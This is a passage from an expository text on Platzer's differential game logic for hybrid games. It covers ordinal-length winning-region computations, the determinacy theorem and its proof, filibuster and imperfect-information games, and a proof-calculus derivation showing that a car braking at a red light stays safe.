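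A play from the empty tank confirms this. In the first round, Angel cannot drain without risking a level below zero, and Demon adds 2 litres. In each later round she drains 1 litre and he adds 2, so the level rises by 1. It reaches 10 after nine rounds and 11 after the tenth. A larger tank only postpones the overflow. With a capacity of 1,000 litres, the controller could avoid overflow for 999 rounds from an empty start, so a test of 500 rounds would not detect the problem.

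If the environment instead adds 0 or 1 litre, the level before Demon's move must be in {0, …, 9}, so the level before Angel's move can be anything from 0 to 10. The first step removes no levels, so later steps remove none either, and every level is winning. Angel wins by draining a litre whenever the tank is not empty.

The set {0, …, 10} is an invariant in this second version, so checking a single round replaces the step-by-step computation.

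### When the computation does not finish

The tank has 11 safe levels, and each step before the last removes at least one, so the computation must end. A car has infinitely many states, and no finite number of steps removes all the losing ones. With the earlier numbers, a car travelling at 20 metres per second, 39 metres from the light, is one metre too close to stop. Under full braking, it stays short of the light for six rounds and passes it in the seventh, so the seventh step removes this state. A faster car that starts just inside its braking distance takes longer to pass the light, and at a high enough speed it can take more than any given number of rounds.

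One can still say what the computation approaches. The states that survive every finite step are those in which the car can stop in time (plus those with x ≤ m and negative v, in which Demon cannot legally move). In the car game this set is the winning region, and another step changes nothing. In other games even infinitely many steps are not enough. Platzer gives this example:

`⟨( (x := x + 1; {x′ = 1}ᵈ) ∪ x := x − 1 )*⟩ 0 ≤ x < 1`

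Angel wants x to end up at least 0 and below 1, and she controls the loop. In each round she may subtract 1 from x or add 1, but if she adds 1, x then drifts upwards for as long as Demon likes. She can win from every real starting value. If x is 3.5, she subtracts 1 three times. If x is −2.5, she adds 1 until x is no longer negative, and then subtracts 1 until x is below 1.

The computation finds these states in two stages. The first step adds the numbers from 1 up to 2, the second those from 2 up to 3, and so on. No finite step adds a negative number, because Demon's drift can carry x beyond any finite limit. Angel can let him drift and still win only once the set contains all numbers from 0 upwards.

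Counting the steps therefore requires *ordinals*, which continue the natural numbers past infinity. The first infinite ordinal is ω. At step ω, the computation collects the results of all the finite steps. Steps ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on follow, and ω·2 comes after all of them.

| Step | Winning states found so far |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 ≤ x < 1 |
| n | 0 ≤ x < n + 1 |
| ω | x ≥ 0 |
| ω + 1 | x ≥ −1 |
| ω + n | x ≥ −n |
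| ω·2 | all real numbers |

Every actual play is finite, but the argument that Angel can win is infinite. From x = −0.5, she cannot say in advance how many rounds will be enough to win, because Demon may drift to a thousand or to a billion. She can give a number only after he has stopped.

This cannot happen without an opponent. If Angel makes all the choices, a win from a given state is a single run with a fixed number of rounds, so that state enters the winning region at some finite step. Platzer proves that step ω is always enough for hybrid systems.

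### How many steps a game can need

Small changes to a game can greatly change the count. If the first branch sets x to 1 instead of adding 1, using it once gets Angel out of the negative numbers, and the computation is complete at step ω + 1. In another of Platzer's games, Angel has to make N counters negative. Whenever she lowers one (except the last), Demon may raise the next one as far as he likes. The computation then takes ω·N steps. If Angel may lower a counter only while the next one is negative, the number rises to ω to the power N, because each time she lowers a counter by one, she may have to do an unlimited amount of work on the counters after it.

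Platzer's general result is that no ordinal below the *Church–Kleene ordinal* is enough for all games. Listing the even natural numbers before the odd ones (0, 2, 4, … and then 1, 3, 5, …) gives a *well-order*, meaning that every descending sequence in it ends. Its length is ω·2, and a computer program can define it by deciding which of any two numbers comes first. Other programs define much longer well-orders in the same way. The Church–Kleene ordinal is the first length that no such program can define.

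The proof turns each such order into a game. Suppose the current number is x and Angel wants it to be 0, the first number in the order. She decides after each round whether to continue. In a round, Demon must replace x with a number that comes earlier in the order, or lose. If x is not in the order, he may choose any number that is. Since every descending sequence ends, he must eventually reach 0 or run out of moves, so Angel wins from every starting number by continuing until then.

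The computation, however, can add a number only after it has added all the earlier ones, because Demon might move to any of them. With the even numbers first, it starts from 0, adds 2, then 4, and has all the even numbers at step ω. Only then can it add 1, and the odd numbers take another ω steps. One final step adds every real number outside the order. An order of length λ therefore yields a game that needs λ + 1 steps. Since this works for every order that a program can decide, the steps needed across all games have no bound below the Church–Kleene ordinal. The same argument covers any well-order that hybrid games can define, so the bound may be higher.

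A program that computes winning regions one step at a time will therefore never finish on some games. This limits the method but does not make the claims unprovable. Platzer gives a short proof for the version of the drift game that sets x to 1.

The drift game would still need ω·2 steps if players could choose only rational durations, because Demon can also drift arbitrarily far in a rational amount of time. Abou El Wafa and Platzer do show, however, that under this restriction every dGL formula has an equivalent in dL, so the games add no expressive power.

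### Two simpler definitions of repetition

A simpler definition of repetition would be convenient, since fixpoints lead to long computations. Platzer examines two alternatives that agree with the fixpoint definition for hybrid systems but give wrong answers for games.

The first is to stop the computation at step ω, which in effect requires Angel to promise a maximum number of rounds before she starts. For the drift game with x := 1, this truncated definition yields only the numbers from 0 upwards. But Angel can also win from every negative number, by using the first branch once and then subtracting 1 until x is below 1. Platzer uses this example to lead his students from the truncated definition to the fixpoint.

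In a safety claim, the same truncation can count an unsafe state as safe. With the players exchanged, Demon chooses the branches and the number of rounds, while Angel chooses the drift and has to keep x out of the interval from 0 to 1. If x starts at −1, Angel can survive a thousand rounds by drifting past 1,000 when Demon uses the first branch, and she can survive any other finite number of rounds the same way. No finite step therefore removes −1, and the truncated definition would count it as safe. But −1 is unsafe, because Demon can wait until Angel has chosen how far to drift and then subtract 1 until x is in the interval.

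The second alternative, *advance notice*, is stricter. The player who controls a loop must announce the exact number of rounds at the beginning. Platzer shows what goes wrong with a game in which x and a both start at 1 and Angel wants x to differ from 1:

`⟨( (x := a; a := 0) ∩ x := 0 )*⟩ x ≠ 1`

Demon can use the 1 stored in a only once. Angel plays one round and checks x. If x is 0, she stops. If x is 1, Demon has used his stored 1, so a second round must set x to 0. Angel can't use this strategy if she has to announce the number of rounds in advance. If she announces five, Demon sets x to 0 four times and saves the stored 1 for the fifth. If she announces none, x is still 1. The truncated definition gives the correct result for this game because Angel never needs more than two rounds.

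When the environment controls the loop, knowing the number of rounds in advance helps the controller. Suppose Angel has the single stored 1 and must have x = 1 when Demon ends the game. If Demon has to announce the number of rounds at the start, Angel saves the 1 for the last round and wins. In dGL, he can stop after the first round if she has not used the 1 and continue if she has. A real controller seldom knows when its journey will end, so a car proved safe under the assumption of advance notice could be safe only at the announced time.

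Advance notice is still a reasonable assumption for some systems, such as a machine that makes a fixed number of parts. In 2012, Platzer and Jan-David Quesel published a logic that focuses on this case and applied it to a robot in an automated factory. dGL can also model this case. The player who controls the loop sets a counter to the number of rounds before the loop starts, each round lowers the counter by 1, and a test at the end checks that it is zero.

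## Determinacy: why the safety claim has a definite answer

When a car is too close to a red light to stop, Angel, the controller, has no winning strategy. Demon, the environment, can win by keeping the car moving until it has passed the light. In some other games, though, neither player has a winning strategy. A game is *determined* if, from every state, one of the two players has a winning strategy. Platzer proved that all hybrid games are determined, and the clause for the dual operator in the last section already relied on this.

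### One winner per play is not enough

In his lecture notes, Platzer separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- Every finished play has exactly one winner.
- From any state, at most one player has a winning strategy (*consistency*).
- From any state, at least one player has a winning strategy (*determinacy*).

Under the rules, every finished play has exactly one winner. A player without a legal move loses at once, and any other play ends either in a goal state or outside the goal. The players therefore cannot both have winning strategies from the same state, a property called consistency. If they did, they could play those strategies against each other, and both would have to win the same play.

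A game is determined if one of the players has a winning strategy, and having exactly one winner in every play does not guarantee this. In matching pennies, two players each put down a coin at the same moment. Angel wins if the coins show the same side, and Demon wins if they differ. Every play has exactly one winner, but neither player has a winning strategy. Angel loses with heads if Demon shows tails, and with tails if Demon shows heads. Demon likewise loses with either side if Angel shows the same one.

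"Angel has no winning strategy" and "Demon has a winning strategy" differ in the order of two quantifiers. The first means that for each of Angel's strategies, Demon has some reply that beats it, possibly a different reply each time. The second means that a single strategy of Demon's beats all of Angel's. Determinacy is the claim that, in hybrid games, Demon can always combine the separate replies into one winning strategy.

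### The theorem and its proof

In dGL, the theorem takes the form

`¬⟨α⟩¬φ ↔ [α]φ`

The left side means that Angel cannot force φ to be false, and the right side means that Demon can force φ to be true. The players want opposite things in the same game α. In his slides, Platzer splits the equivalence into its two directions. Read from right to left it is consistency, or ¬([α]φ ∧ ⟨α⟩¬φ). Read from left to right it is determinacy, or ⟨α⟩¬φ ∨ [α]φ. If φ means "unsafe", the theorem becomes a statement about safety claims:

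`¬⟨game⟩ safe ↔ [game] ¬safe`

The proof compares Angel's winning region win(α, X) with Demon's, which we write dem(α, X). Separate clauses define Demon's region, and they follow from which player makes each choice. Xᶜ is the set of states outside X.

| Game | dem(game, X) |
|---|---|
| `x := θ` | the states that land in X once x has the value θ |
| `{x′ = θ & ψ}` | the states from which the motion is in X at every moment when Angel may stop it |
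| `?ψ` | the states that lie in X or make ψ false |
| `α ∪ β` | dem(α, X) ∩ dem(β, X) |
| `α; β` | dem(α, dem(β, X)) |
| `α*` | the largest set Y that lies inside both X and dem(α, Y) |
| `αᵈ` | everything outside dem(α, Xᶜ) |

Platzer shows that, for every game α and every set X,

`dem(α, X) = win(α, Xᶜ)ᶜ`

so Demon can force X from exactly those states from which Angel cannot force the opposite. He argues by induction on the structure of the game. The equation holds for the simplest games, and if it holds for the parts of a game, with any goal, it also holds for the whole.

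An assignment involves no choice, and the new state is either in X or outside it. With a differential equation, Angel fails to reach Xᶜ if and only if the state is in X at every moment when she may stop. If ψ is false at the start, she may not stop at any moment, and Demon wins because Angel has no legal move. At a test, Angel wins in the states of Xᶜ where ψ is true, and Demon wins in the states that are in X or where ψ is false.

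For a choice α ∪ β, Angel can force Xᶜ exactly when she can force it in α or in β. If she can force it in neither, then by the induction hypothesis Demon can force X in both, so he wins whichever game she picks. In symbols, the complement of win(α, Xᶜ) ∪ win(β, Xᶜ) is dem(α, X) ∩ dem(β, X). For a sequence α; β, one applies the hypothesis first to β, with the goal X, and then to α, with the goal dem(β, X).

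Repetition looks harder because its clauses use smallest and largest sets, but complements turn one into the other. Angel's region win(α*, Xᶜ) is the smallest set Z that contains both Xᶜ and win(α, Z). Let Y be the complement of such a candidate Z. Taking complements reverses inclusions, which gives two translations:

- Z contains Xᶜ exactly if Y lies inside X.
- Z contains win(α, Z) exactly if Y lies inside win(α, Yᶜ)ᶜ, which by the induction hypothesis is dem(α, Y).

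So the complements of Angel's candidates are exactly the sets Y that lie inside both X and dem(α, Y). The complement of the smallest candidate is the largest such set, which is the table's definition of dem(α*, X). Demon can return to Y in every round. Angel must eventually stop, and she loses because Y contains no state where she would want to stop.

For the dual, the clause for Angel gives win(αᵈ, Xᶜ) = win(α, X)ᶜ, so the complement of win(αᵈ, Xᶜ) is win(α, X). The clause for Demon gives dem(αᵈ, X) = dem(α, Xᶜ)ᶜ. By the induction hypothesis for α, with Xᶜ as the goal, dem(α, Xᶜ) is win(α, X)ᶜ, so its complement is also win(α, X) and the two sides agree. We would expect this from the rules, since in αᵈ Demon makes the moves that Angel makes in α.

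The two dual clauses define a win for one player as the absence of a win for the other. This isn't circular, because each use of the dual depends only on the determinacy of the smaller game inside it. Platzer's second definition, which represents games as trees with explicit strategies, confirms this. If the regions for α match what the players can actually do in α, then by the theorem for α, the states outside win(α, Xᶜ) are those from which Demon has an actual strategy for X. In αᵈ that strategy belongs to Angel, so the clause for win(αᵈ, X) also describes actual strategies.

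### Why the proof is so short

Determinacy has been much harder to prove for other games. In 1953, David Gale and Frank Stewart studied games in which two players take turns forever and a fixed set of infinite sequences determines who wins. Both players have perfect information and every play has a winner, but the axiom of choice implies that some of these games are not determined, because one can construct a winning set for which neither player has a winning strategy.

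Gale and Stewart proved determinacy for *open* winning sets, where a player who wins has secured the win after finitely many moves, and for their complements. In 1975, Donald Martin extended this to all *Borel* sets, which are built from open sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. Harvey Friedman had shown in 1971 that any proof of Martin's result must repeatedly use the axiom of replacement, a principle of set theory that theorems about such small objects normally don't need.

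dGL avoids all this because every play ends, and either its last state or a broken rule settles who has won. To use Martin's theorem, one would have to add endless plays to the game, assign a winner to each of them, including those with loops inside loops, and show that the resulting set is Borel. Platzer remarks that the theorem doesn't even fit the way dGL nests smallest and largest sets. His own proof needs little more than complements, unions and intersections, since the definition of repetition has already dealt with the infinite part.

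The short proof does not give a method for finding the winner. Computing a winning region step by step can still require more steps after infinitely many, as the last section showed.

### Games that nearly have no answer

A filibuster is a speech that a politician keeps going to prevent a vote. Platzer uses the name for this claim:

`⟨(x := 0 ∩ x := 1)*⟩ x = 0`

Angel wants x to be 0 and decides after each round whether to play another. In each round, Demon sets x to 0 or 1. Suppose x starts at 1. Angel plays a round, and Demon sets x to 1 again. Demon will keep choosing 1, so Angel will keep playing. If the game could go on for ever, each player could keep the other from winning, so neither would have a winning strategy.

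The rule that Angel must eventually stop breaks the deadlock. If she plays at least one round, x is 1 when she stops, so Demon wins. She wins only if x is 0 at the start, by playing no rounds. The formula is therefore equivalent to x = 0.

The definite answer depends on the rule that Angel loses if play never ends. If an endless play were a win for Angel, she would win from every state by never stopping. If it were a draw, neither player would have a winning strategy from x = 1. Defining Angel's region as the *smallest* candidate builds in the rule that she loses.

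Stalling also occurs in games that look less contrived. In another of Platzer's examples, Angel wants to bring x to at least 0 and below 1:

`⟨( (x := x + 1; {x′ = x²}ᵈ) ∪ (x := x − 1 ∩ x := x − 2) )*⟩ 0 ≤ x < 1`

Angel can raise x by 1, after which Demon may let it drift upwards, or she can have it lowered by either 1 or 2, whichever Demon chooses. Suppose x is 1.5. If Angel has it lowered, Demon subtracts 2, which gives −0.5. If she then adds 1, x becomes 0.5, but Demon lets it drift back to 1.5 before she can stop. Angel can repeat this cycle as often as she likes. Her other moves from 1.5 don't help either, so Demon wins.

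The next table lists Platzer's filibuster games, a game where a player might wait forever, and a game where a player gets stuck.

| Claim | What could leave it undecided | Rule that decides it | Where Angel wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| `⟨(x := 0 ∩ x := 1)*⟩ x = 0` | Angel keeps repeating | Angel must stop | x = 0 |
| `⟨(x := 0 ∪ x := 1)×⟩ x = 0` | Demon keeps repeating | Demon must stop | x = 0 |
| `⟨(x := 0; {x′ = 1}ᵈ)*⟩ x = 0` | Angel keeps repeating | Angel must stop | x = 0 |
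| `⟨({x′ = 1}ᵈ; x := 0)*⟩ x = 0` | Demon lets time run for ever | every duration is a finite number | everywhere |
| `⟨(?x > 0)ᵈ⟩ x > 0` | Demon has no legal move | a stuck player loses, so there are no draws | everywhere |

The second row, the dual filibuster, has the form of a safety claim. Angel must keep x at 0 for as long as Demon wants to continue. She sets x to 0 in every round, so Demon could deny her the win only by never letting the game end. Without the rule that he must eventually stop, no controller could win a safety game.

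In the third row, the continuous filibuster, Demon lets x drift upward instead of choosing 1. Each round resets x to 0 and then lets Demon move it to some positive number, so Angel again never finds x at 0 when a round ends. The fourth row has the same two steps in the opposite order. Angel now wins after one round, because Demon can drift for as long as he likes but must eventually stop. The example of the forest department that restocks its prey and predators relies on the same rule.

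The last row would be a stalemate in chess, which counts as a draw. Platzer handles applications that have draws as Ernst Zermelo did in 1913, by studying two games, one for each player, and counting a draw as a loss for that player. Both games are determined, so from every chess position either White can force a win or Black can force at least a draw.

### What a false safety claim means

Determinacy matters most in practice when a safety claim is false. If Angel has no winning strategy from some state, Demon has a single strategy there that defeats every possible controller. He wins either by causing a violation or by leaving Angel without a legal move. In the tank that always overflows, his strategy is to add two litres in every round. Better software can't help, so the engineer has to change the physical system, restrict the starting states or find grounds for assuming a weaker Demon.

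Three other findings can be mistaken for this one. The first is a failed search for a proof. If a theorem prover cannot find a proof of ⟨game⟩ safe, either player may still have a winning strategy. Determinacy guarantees that either ⟨game⟩ safe or [game] ¬safe is true in each state, but it does not show which. An engineer who suspects that ⟨game⟩ safe is false can try to prove [game] ¬safe for particular states. If that succeeds, no safety proof exists for those states.

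A controller can also fail even when the claim is true. In the car game from 50 metres, a controller that accelerates in the first round loses, although braking at once would have won. A recorded crash therefore shows that the controller driving the car was unsafe, but refuting the claim requires a strategy for Demon that beats every controller.

A claim with a precondition, P → ⟨game⟩ safe, can fail to be valid because of only a few states. If P for the car is just x ≤ m and v ≥ 0, the claim is not valid, because at 20 metres per second Demon wins from 39 metres, although Angel still wins from 50. Determinacy applies to each state separately, so invalidity means only that Demon wins from at least one state that satisfies P.

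Determinacy also means that only one player's winning region has to be computed, since the other's is its complement. The proof system for dGL likewise needs basic rules for only one of the two operators, because the axiom ¬⟨α⟩¬φ ↔ [α]φ yields the rules for the other.

The determinacy proof shows that one of the two players has a winning strategy by ruling out the case where neither does, so it does not provide a strategy that could be programmed into a car. *Constructive Hybrid Games in Game Logic* describes a constructive counterpart of dGL, which a later section discusses.

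### Is determinacy really needed?

The argument from determinacy to a meaningful safety claim has several premises, and they are not equally secure:

1. The claim ⟨game⟩ safe is true in a state exactly if Angel has a winning strategy from there.
2. Every play ends, and exactly one player wins it.
3. Whoever has to move knows the current state.
4. Under these rules, one of the players has a winning strategy from each state.
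5. So wherever the claim is false, Demon has one strategy that defeats every controller.
6. The moves in the game, their order and what the players know match the real system.
7. So wherever the claim is false, the real environment is capable of defeating every controller.

Premise 1 is a definition, premise 2 follows from the rules, and premise 4 is the theorem. Step 5 then follows by elimination. An argument about a real car can go wrong at premises 3 and 6, because no theorem about the game can establish them. Even if both hold, a false safety claim means only that nobody can guarantee safety. A crash may still be unlikely.

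One can object that premise 1 already gives the claim a definite truth value, because in every game, determined or not, Angel either has a winning strategy or does not. In matching pennies, for example, "Angel has a winning strategy" is false. On this view, determinacy affects only how the negation is read. One could define [α]φ as an abbreviation for ¬⟨α⟩¬φ and read it as "Angel cannot prevent φ", without mentioning a strategy for Demon.

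The objection is right about truth values. Platzer writes that the operators have classical truth values only if one of the players always has a winning strategy. That claim is too strong if a truth value just means true or false. He also grants that he could have defined [α]φ by the equivalence, which would have been easier but would have hidden determinacy and the role of [α] as the operator for Demon's strategies.

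Determinacy affects more than how we read a formula, because the dual operator occurs inside games. Suppose we added matching pennies to dGL as a new basic game π and kept the clause for the dual. Angel cannot force the coins to differ in π, so ⟨π⟩ differ is false. By the dual clause, ⟨πᵈ⟩ match is then true. But πᵈ is just matching pennies with the players' coins exchanged, so Angel has no winning strategy there either. The formula would be true even though no controller can guarantee a match, and if "match" stood for "safe", this would be a false safety proof.

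A logician could avoid this by dropping the complement and giving each of Demon's operators its own clause. Claims that Angel wins would then be sound even for undetermined games. Alternating-time temporal logic, which describes games with simultaneous moves, does something similar. In that logic, denying that a group can bring about a result means only that the group cannot avoid the opposite result. The drawback is that a false claim no longer implies that the other side has a winning strategy, so a reader learns that each controller fails against some environment, but not that a single environment defeats every controller.

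### Players whose goals are not opposite

Determinacy also assumes that the players have exactly opposite goals. This doesn't hold for two pilots on a collision course, who both want to avoid a crash. *Semi-Competitive Differential Game Logic* (Butte and Platzer, 2025) gives each player a separate goal and assumes that a player with several ways to win picks one that lets the other win too. In dGL, `⟨(x := 1 ∪ x := 0)ᵈ⟩ x = 1` is false because Demon chooses 0. Under the paper's assumption, if Demon's own goal is met either way, he chooses 1 and both players win.

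The two winning regions now overlap, and some states belong to neither. For example, neither player wins the game x := 0 if one wants x = 1 and the other wants x = 2. Butte and Platzer show that Angel wins a game of this kind exactly when she can win against a hostile Demon or the two players together could reach a state that satisfies both goals. If the goals are opposite, no state satisfies both, and the game is determined again.

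For the pilots, a false dGL claim can therefore be too pessimistic, because Demon could force a collision that the other pilot would not want. A proof that assumes the other pilot will cooperate covers more situations, but Butte and Platzer warn that willing partners can still misunderstand each other and crash.

With three players, determinacy still applies once a coalition is fixed, but it does not settle which coalition will form. *Three-player Differential Game Logic* (Butte, 2026) gives the example of a car driver and a motorcyclist who both need the last five litres at a filling station, where the attendant does not care who gets them. Neither driver can force a win alone, but either can win together with the attendant. For any fixed coalition, Butte turns the game into a two-player game of dGL by treating the members as Angel and everybody else as Demon. Determinacy then applies: either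 the coalition can reach its goal or the others can jointly prevent it.

### Simultaneous moves and hidden information

dGL can express matching pennies only if one player moves first. With x as Demon's coin and y as Angel's, the two versions are

`⟨(x := 0 ∩ x := 1); (y := 0 ∪ y := 1)⟩ x = y`

`⟨(y := 0 ∪ y := 1); (x := 0 ∩ x := 1)⟩ x = y`

In the upper game, Angel sees Demon's coin and copies it, so she wins from every state. In the lower game, Demon sees Angel's coin and wins from every state. Both games are determined, but they differ from the game people play with real coins, in which neither player sees the other's coin before choosing.

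The same problem arises when a delivery robot meets a trolley in a two-lane corridor and both must pick a lane at the same instant. The robot is safe only if they pick different lanes. Neither the robot nor an adversarial trolley has a winning strategy. The robot could toss a coin and avoid the trolley half the time, but a strategy that works half the time doesn't win in dGL. Platzer points out that a hybrid game is played once, and that a system that loses even once may already have violated a safety-critical property.

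As Platzer notes, simultaneous moves are equivalent to moves in turn where the second player doesn't see the first player's choice. This breaks the proof of determinacy at the clause for choice, which puts a state into Angel's winning region if one of her options wins *in that state*. The robot wins by going right when the trolley is in the left lane and by going left when it is in the right lane, so the clause counts both states as winning. But a robot that cannot see the trolley cannot tell the two states apart, so it would need one option that wins in both.

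Such restrictions are hard to express in ordinary logic. In "for every x there is a y", the choice of y may depend on x. Suppose two controllers each read a different sensor, and each must choose a response from its own reading alone. Stating this takes four quantifiers, one for each reading and each response, and no way of writing them in a row expresses both restrictions. Logicians instead use *Henkin quantifiers*, which state explicitly which choice may depend on which. Platzer gives them as the reason imperfect information is difficult to add to dGL.

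A dGL claim can still be useful when sensors hide part of the state. If the claim is false for a controller that knows the full state, it is also false for one that knows only part of it. In that case Demon has a strategy that beats every fully informed controller, and a partly informed controller can do nothing that a fully informed one could not.

A true claim still holds for a controller that can't observe the whole state only if Angel has a winning strategy that doesn't use the hidden part. In the car game, always braking wins from every state that satisfies the precondition, and it needs no sensors once the car has started in one. EVE's strategy of copying WALL-E's acceleration doesn't work for a robot that can't measure that acceleration.

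If Angel wins even when she has to move first, as in the lower version of matching pennies, a real controller can win without knowing what Demon will choose. If she loses, the result is weaker than usual, because Demon's winning strategy depends on seeing her move, which the real environment may be unable to do, as with the trolley.

Changing the order does not help when a value stays hidden for many rounds, because once Demon has chosen the value, it is part of the state and Angel's strategy can use it in the next round. Adding a variable for the sensor reading is not enough either, because Angel's strategy can still use the true value. The modeller can prevent this by fixing a rule that mentions only the reading and letting Demon choose freely among the actions the rule permits, as in a dL claim. Angel then has no decisions left in which she could use the hidden value.

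Suppose the car's measured distance to the light may be wrong by up to three metres, while its measured speed is exact. At 20 metres per second, the car needs at least 54.35 metres to accelerate safely, so the controller must require a reading of at least 57.35 metres. A proof that this rule is safe covers every error within the limit. But the car will sometimes brake at 56 metres, where a controller with exact sensors could have accelerated.

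## Proving that the controller wins

Computing a winning region step by step may never finish, but even then a proof can be short. dGL therefore has a *proof calculus*, made up of axioms, which are formula patterns valid for every game, and rules that derive valid formulas from other valid formulas. As before, Angel is the controller and Demon is the environment.

### Taking a game apart

The axioms restate the clauses for winning regions as formulas. Platzer gives one for each operator:

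| Game | Axiom | Game reading |
|---|---|---|
| assignment | `⟨x := θ⟩φ(x) ↔ φ(θ)` | nobody chooses, so φ must hold for the new value |
| test | `⟨?ψ⟩φ ↔ ψ ∧ φ` | Angel loses if ψ is false, and a test cannot bring her any closer to φ |
| choice | `⟨α ∪ β⟩φ ↔ ⟨α⟩φ ∨ ⟨β⟩φ` | one option that she can win is enough |
| sequence | `⟨α; β⟩φ ↔ ⟨α⟩⟨β⟩φ` | she plays α to reach a state from which she can win β |
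| dual | `⟨αᵈ⟩φ ↔ ¬⟨α⟩¬φ` | she wins with the roles exchanged if the player who now has her old moves cannot force ¬φ |
| differential equation | `⟨x′ = θ⟩φ(x) ↔ ∃s ≥ 0 φ(y(s))` | there is a moment s at which stopping wins, where y is the solution that starts at x |
| repetition | `⟨α*⟩φ ↔ φ ∨ ⟨α⟩⟨α*⟩φ` | she stops at the goal, or plays a round and faces the same decision again |

Each axiom except the one for repetition replaces a claim about a game with claims about simpler games. To prove a claim about a game without loops, one applies the axioms until only a formula about real numbers remains. Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide whether any such formula is true, although the usual method's running time can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables.

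Demon's operators need no axioms of their own. In his slides, Platzer derives the axiom for Demon's choice from its definition, (αᵈ ∪ βᵈ)ᵈ:

`⟨α ∩ β⟩φ ↔ ¬⟨αᵈ ∪ βᵈ⟩¬φ ↔ ¬(⟨αᵈ⟩¬φ ∨ ⟨βᵈ⟩¬φ) ↔ ⟨α⟩φ ∧ ⟨β⟩φ`

So when Demon makes the choice, "or" becomes "and". Likewise, when he controls the motion, "there is a moment" in the axiom for differential equations becomes "at every moment".

The axiom for differential equations doesn't cover a condition ψ that must hold during the motion, so Platzer first replaces such conditions with a small extra game. Angel follows the differential equation without being restricted by ψ. Demon may then run a copy of the motion backwards to any earlier moment, and Angel loses if ψ is false there.

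### Rules for repetition

The repetition axiom only unrolls one round of a loop, and the same loop appears again on the right. To finish a proof about a loop, one needs rules:

- *Monotonicity*: from φ → ψ, derive ⟨α⟩φ → ⟨α⟩ψ. An easier goal is at least as easy to win.
- *Fixpoint*: from (φ ∨ ⟨α⟩ψ) → ψ, derive ⟨α*⟩φ → ψ. If ψ holds in every goal state and in every state from which Angel can force ψ in one round, then she can win the loop only from states where ψ holds.
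- *Induction*: from ψ → ⟨α⟩ψ, derive ψ → ⟨α×⟩ψ. If Angel can always restore ψ in one round, she can keep it true for as long as Demon continues.

Platzer states induction for Demon in a loop that Angel controls. This version exchanges the players and follows from the fixpoint rule. By the definition of Demon's loop and the dual axiom, ⟨α×⟩ψ means ¬⟨(αᵈ)*⟩¬ψ. If ψ → ⟨α⟩ψ is valid, then by contraposition so is ⟨αᵈ⟩¬ψ → ¬ψ. The fixpoint rule then yields ⟨(αᵈ)*⟩¬ψ → ¬ψ, and a second contraposition gives ψ → ⟨α×⟩ψ.

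The dual filibuster from the previous section, in which Angel must keep x at 0, has a short proof. With x = 0 as the invariant, the choice and assignment axioms reduce the proof obligation for one round to "0 = 0 or 1 = 0", which is true.

Induction suits safety claims, in which Angel only has to maintain something. When she controls the loop and has to reach a goal, the proof uses the repetition axiom differently. Take the version of the drift game in which her first branch sets x to 1:

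`⟨( (x := 1; {x′ = 1}ᵈ) ∪ x := x − 1 )*⟩ 0 ≤ x < 1`

Let W be any set of numbers that meets the axiom's requirements for a winning region. Then W contains the numbers from 0 up to 1, and it contains x whenever it contains x − 1. If W contains every number from 1 upwards, it also contains every real number, because Angel can use the first branch from anywhere. Adding 1 repeatedly shows that W contains all numbers from 0 upwards, so it contains every real number. The actual winning region is one such W, so Angel wins from every state. The proof doesn't depend on the number of rounds, so it holds even though Demon's drift has no limit.

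### The car stops in time

The claim about the car at the red light was

`v² ≤ 2B(m − x) ∧ v ≥ 0 ∧ A > 0 ∧ B > 0 ∧ T > 0 → ⟨game⟩ x ≤ m`

Let J be the formula v ≥ 0 ∧ v² ≤ 2B(m − x), together with the assumptions that A, B and T are positive. By induction and monotonicity, it is enough to prove three things:

1. The precondition implies J. The two are the same formula.
2. J implies x ≤ m, as in the dL proof.
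3. From any state where J holds, Angel can play one round and end in a state where J holds.

For the third, write "motion" for the differential equation with its domain v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T. The sequence axiom splits the round into its steps, and the choice axiom then gives

`⟨a := A⟩⟨t := 0⟩⟨motionᵈ⟩J ∨ ⟨a := −B⟩⟨t := 0⟩⟨motionᵈ⟩J`

Only one side has to be true, and whoever writes the proof must choose which side to prove in each state. These choices make up Angel's strategy. We choose braking in every state.

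The assignments set a to −B and the clock to zero. After s seconds of braking, the velocity is v − Bs and the position is x + vs − Bs²/2. Demon picks s, so J has to hold for every s that the domain permits. The domain already guarantees that v − Bs ≥ 0. What remains is

`(v − Bs)² ≤ 2B(m − x − vs + Bs²/2)`

The left side expands to v² − 2Bvs + B²s² and the right side to 2B(m − x) − 2Bvs + B²s². The terms with s cancel, leaving v² ≤ 2B(m − x), which follows from J. Always braking therefore wins from every state that satisfies the precondition.

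### When is it safe to accelerate?

The other side of the "or" says when Angel can accelerate without losing J. After s seconds of acceleration, the velocity is v + As and the position is x + vs + As²/2. The same calculation gives

`v² + (A + B)(2vs + As²) ≤ 2B(m − x)`

This must hold for every s up to T. Since v is not negative, the left side grows with s, so if the condition holds at s = T, it holds at every earlier moment. The condition at s = T is the test χ from the dL model.

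With A = 2, B = 5, T = 0.5 and v = 10, the car needs 100/10 = 10 metres to stop if it brakes immediately. If it accelerates for half a second first, it covers 5.25 metres, reaches 11 metres per second and then needs another 12.1 metres to stop, for a total of 17.35 metres.

| Distance to the light at 10 m/s | If Angel brakes now | If Angel accelerates now |
|---|---|---|
| less than 10 m | Demon can win | Demon can win |
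| from 10 m to just under 17.35 m | Angel can still win | Demon can win |
| 17.35 m or more | Angel can still win | Angel can still win |

The proof so far supports only the table's entries for Angel. The others need a strategy for Demon.

### Outside the invariant, Demon wins

Suppose v ≥ 0 and D > 0, where D = v² − 2B(m − x). Braking leaves D unchanged, as in the dL proof. While the car accelerates, D changes at the rate 2(A + B)v, which is never negative. Angel therefore cannot reduce D.

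As long as the car has not passed the light, 2B(m − x) is at least zero, so v² is at least D. The car's speed therefore cannot fall below √D, and the car cannot stop before the light. Until the car passes the light, Demon lets every round last the full T seconds, which moves the car at least T√D metres. Once it has passed, he stops the motion and ends the game.

When the car is 9 metres from the light and moving at 10 metres per second, D is 100 − 90 = 10. The car's speed never drops below 3.16 metres per second, so it covers at least 1.58 metres a round and passes the light within six rounds. Under full braking, it passes the light in the third round.

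This proves the counter-claim `[game] x > m` for every state with v ≥ 0 outside J. So among the states in which the car is not rolling backwards, J is exactly Angel's winning region, and no controller can win from any of the others. The proof sets a bound on the number of rounds before play begins. David Harel's convergence rule for programs formalises arguments that count down from such a bound, and Platzer notes that the rule remains sound for games, although the calculus doesn't need it.

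### Equations without a usable solution

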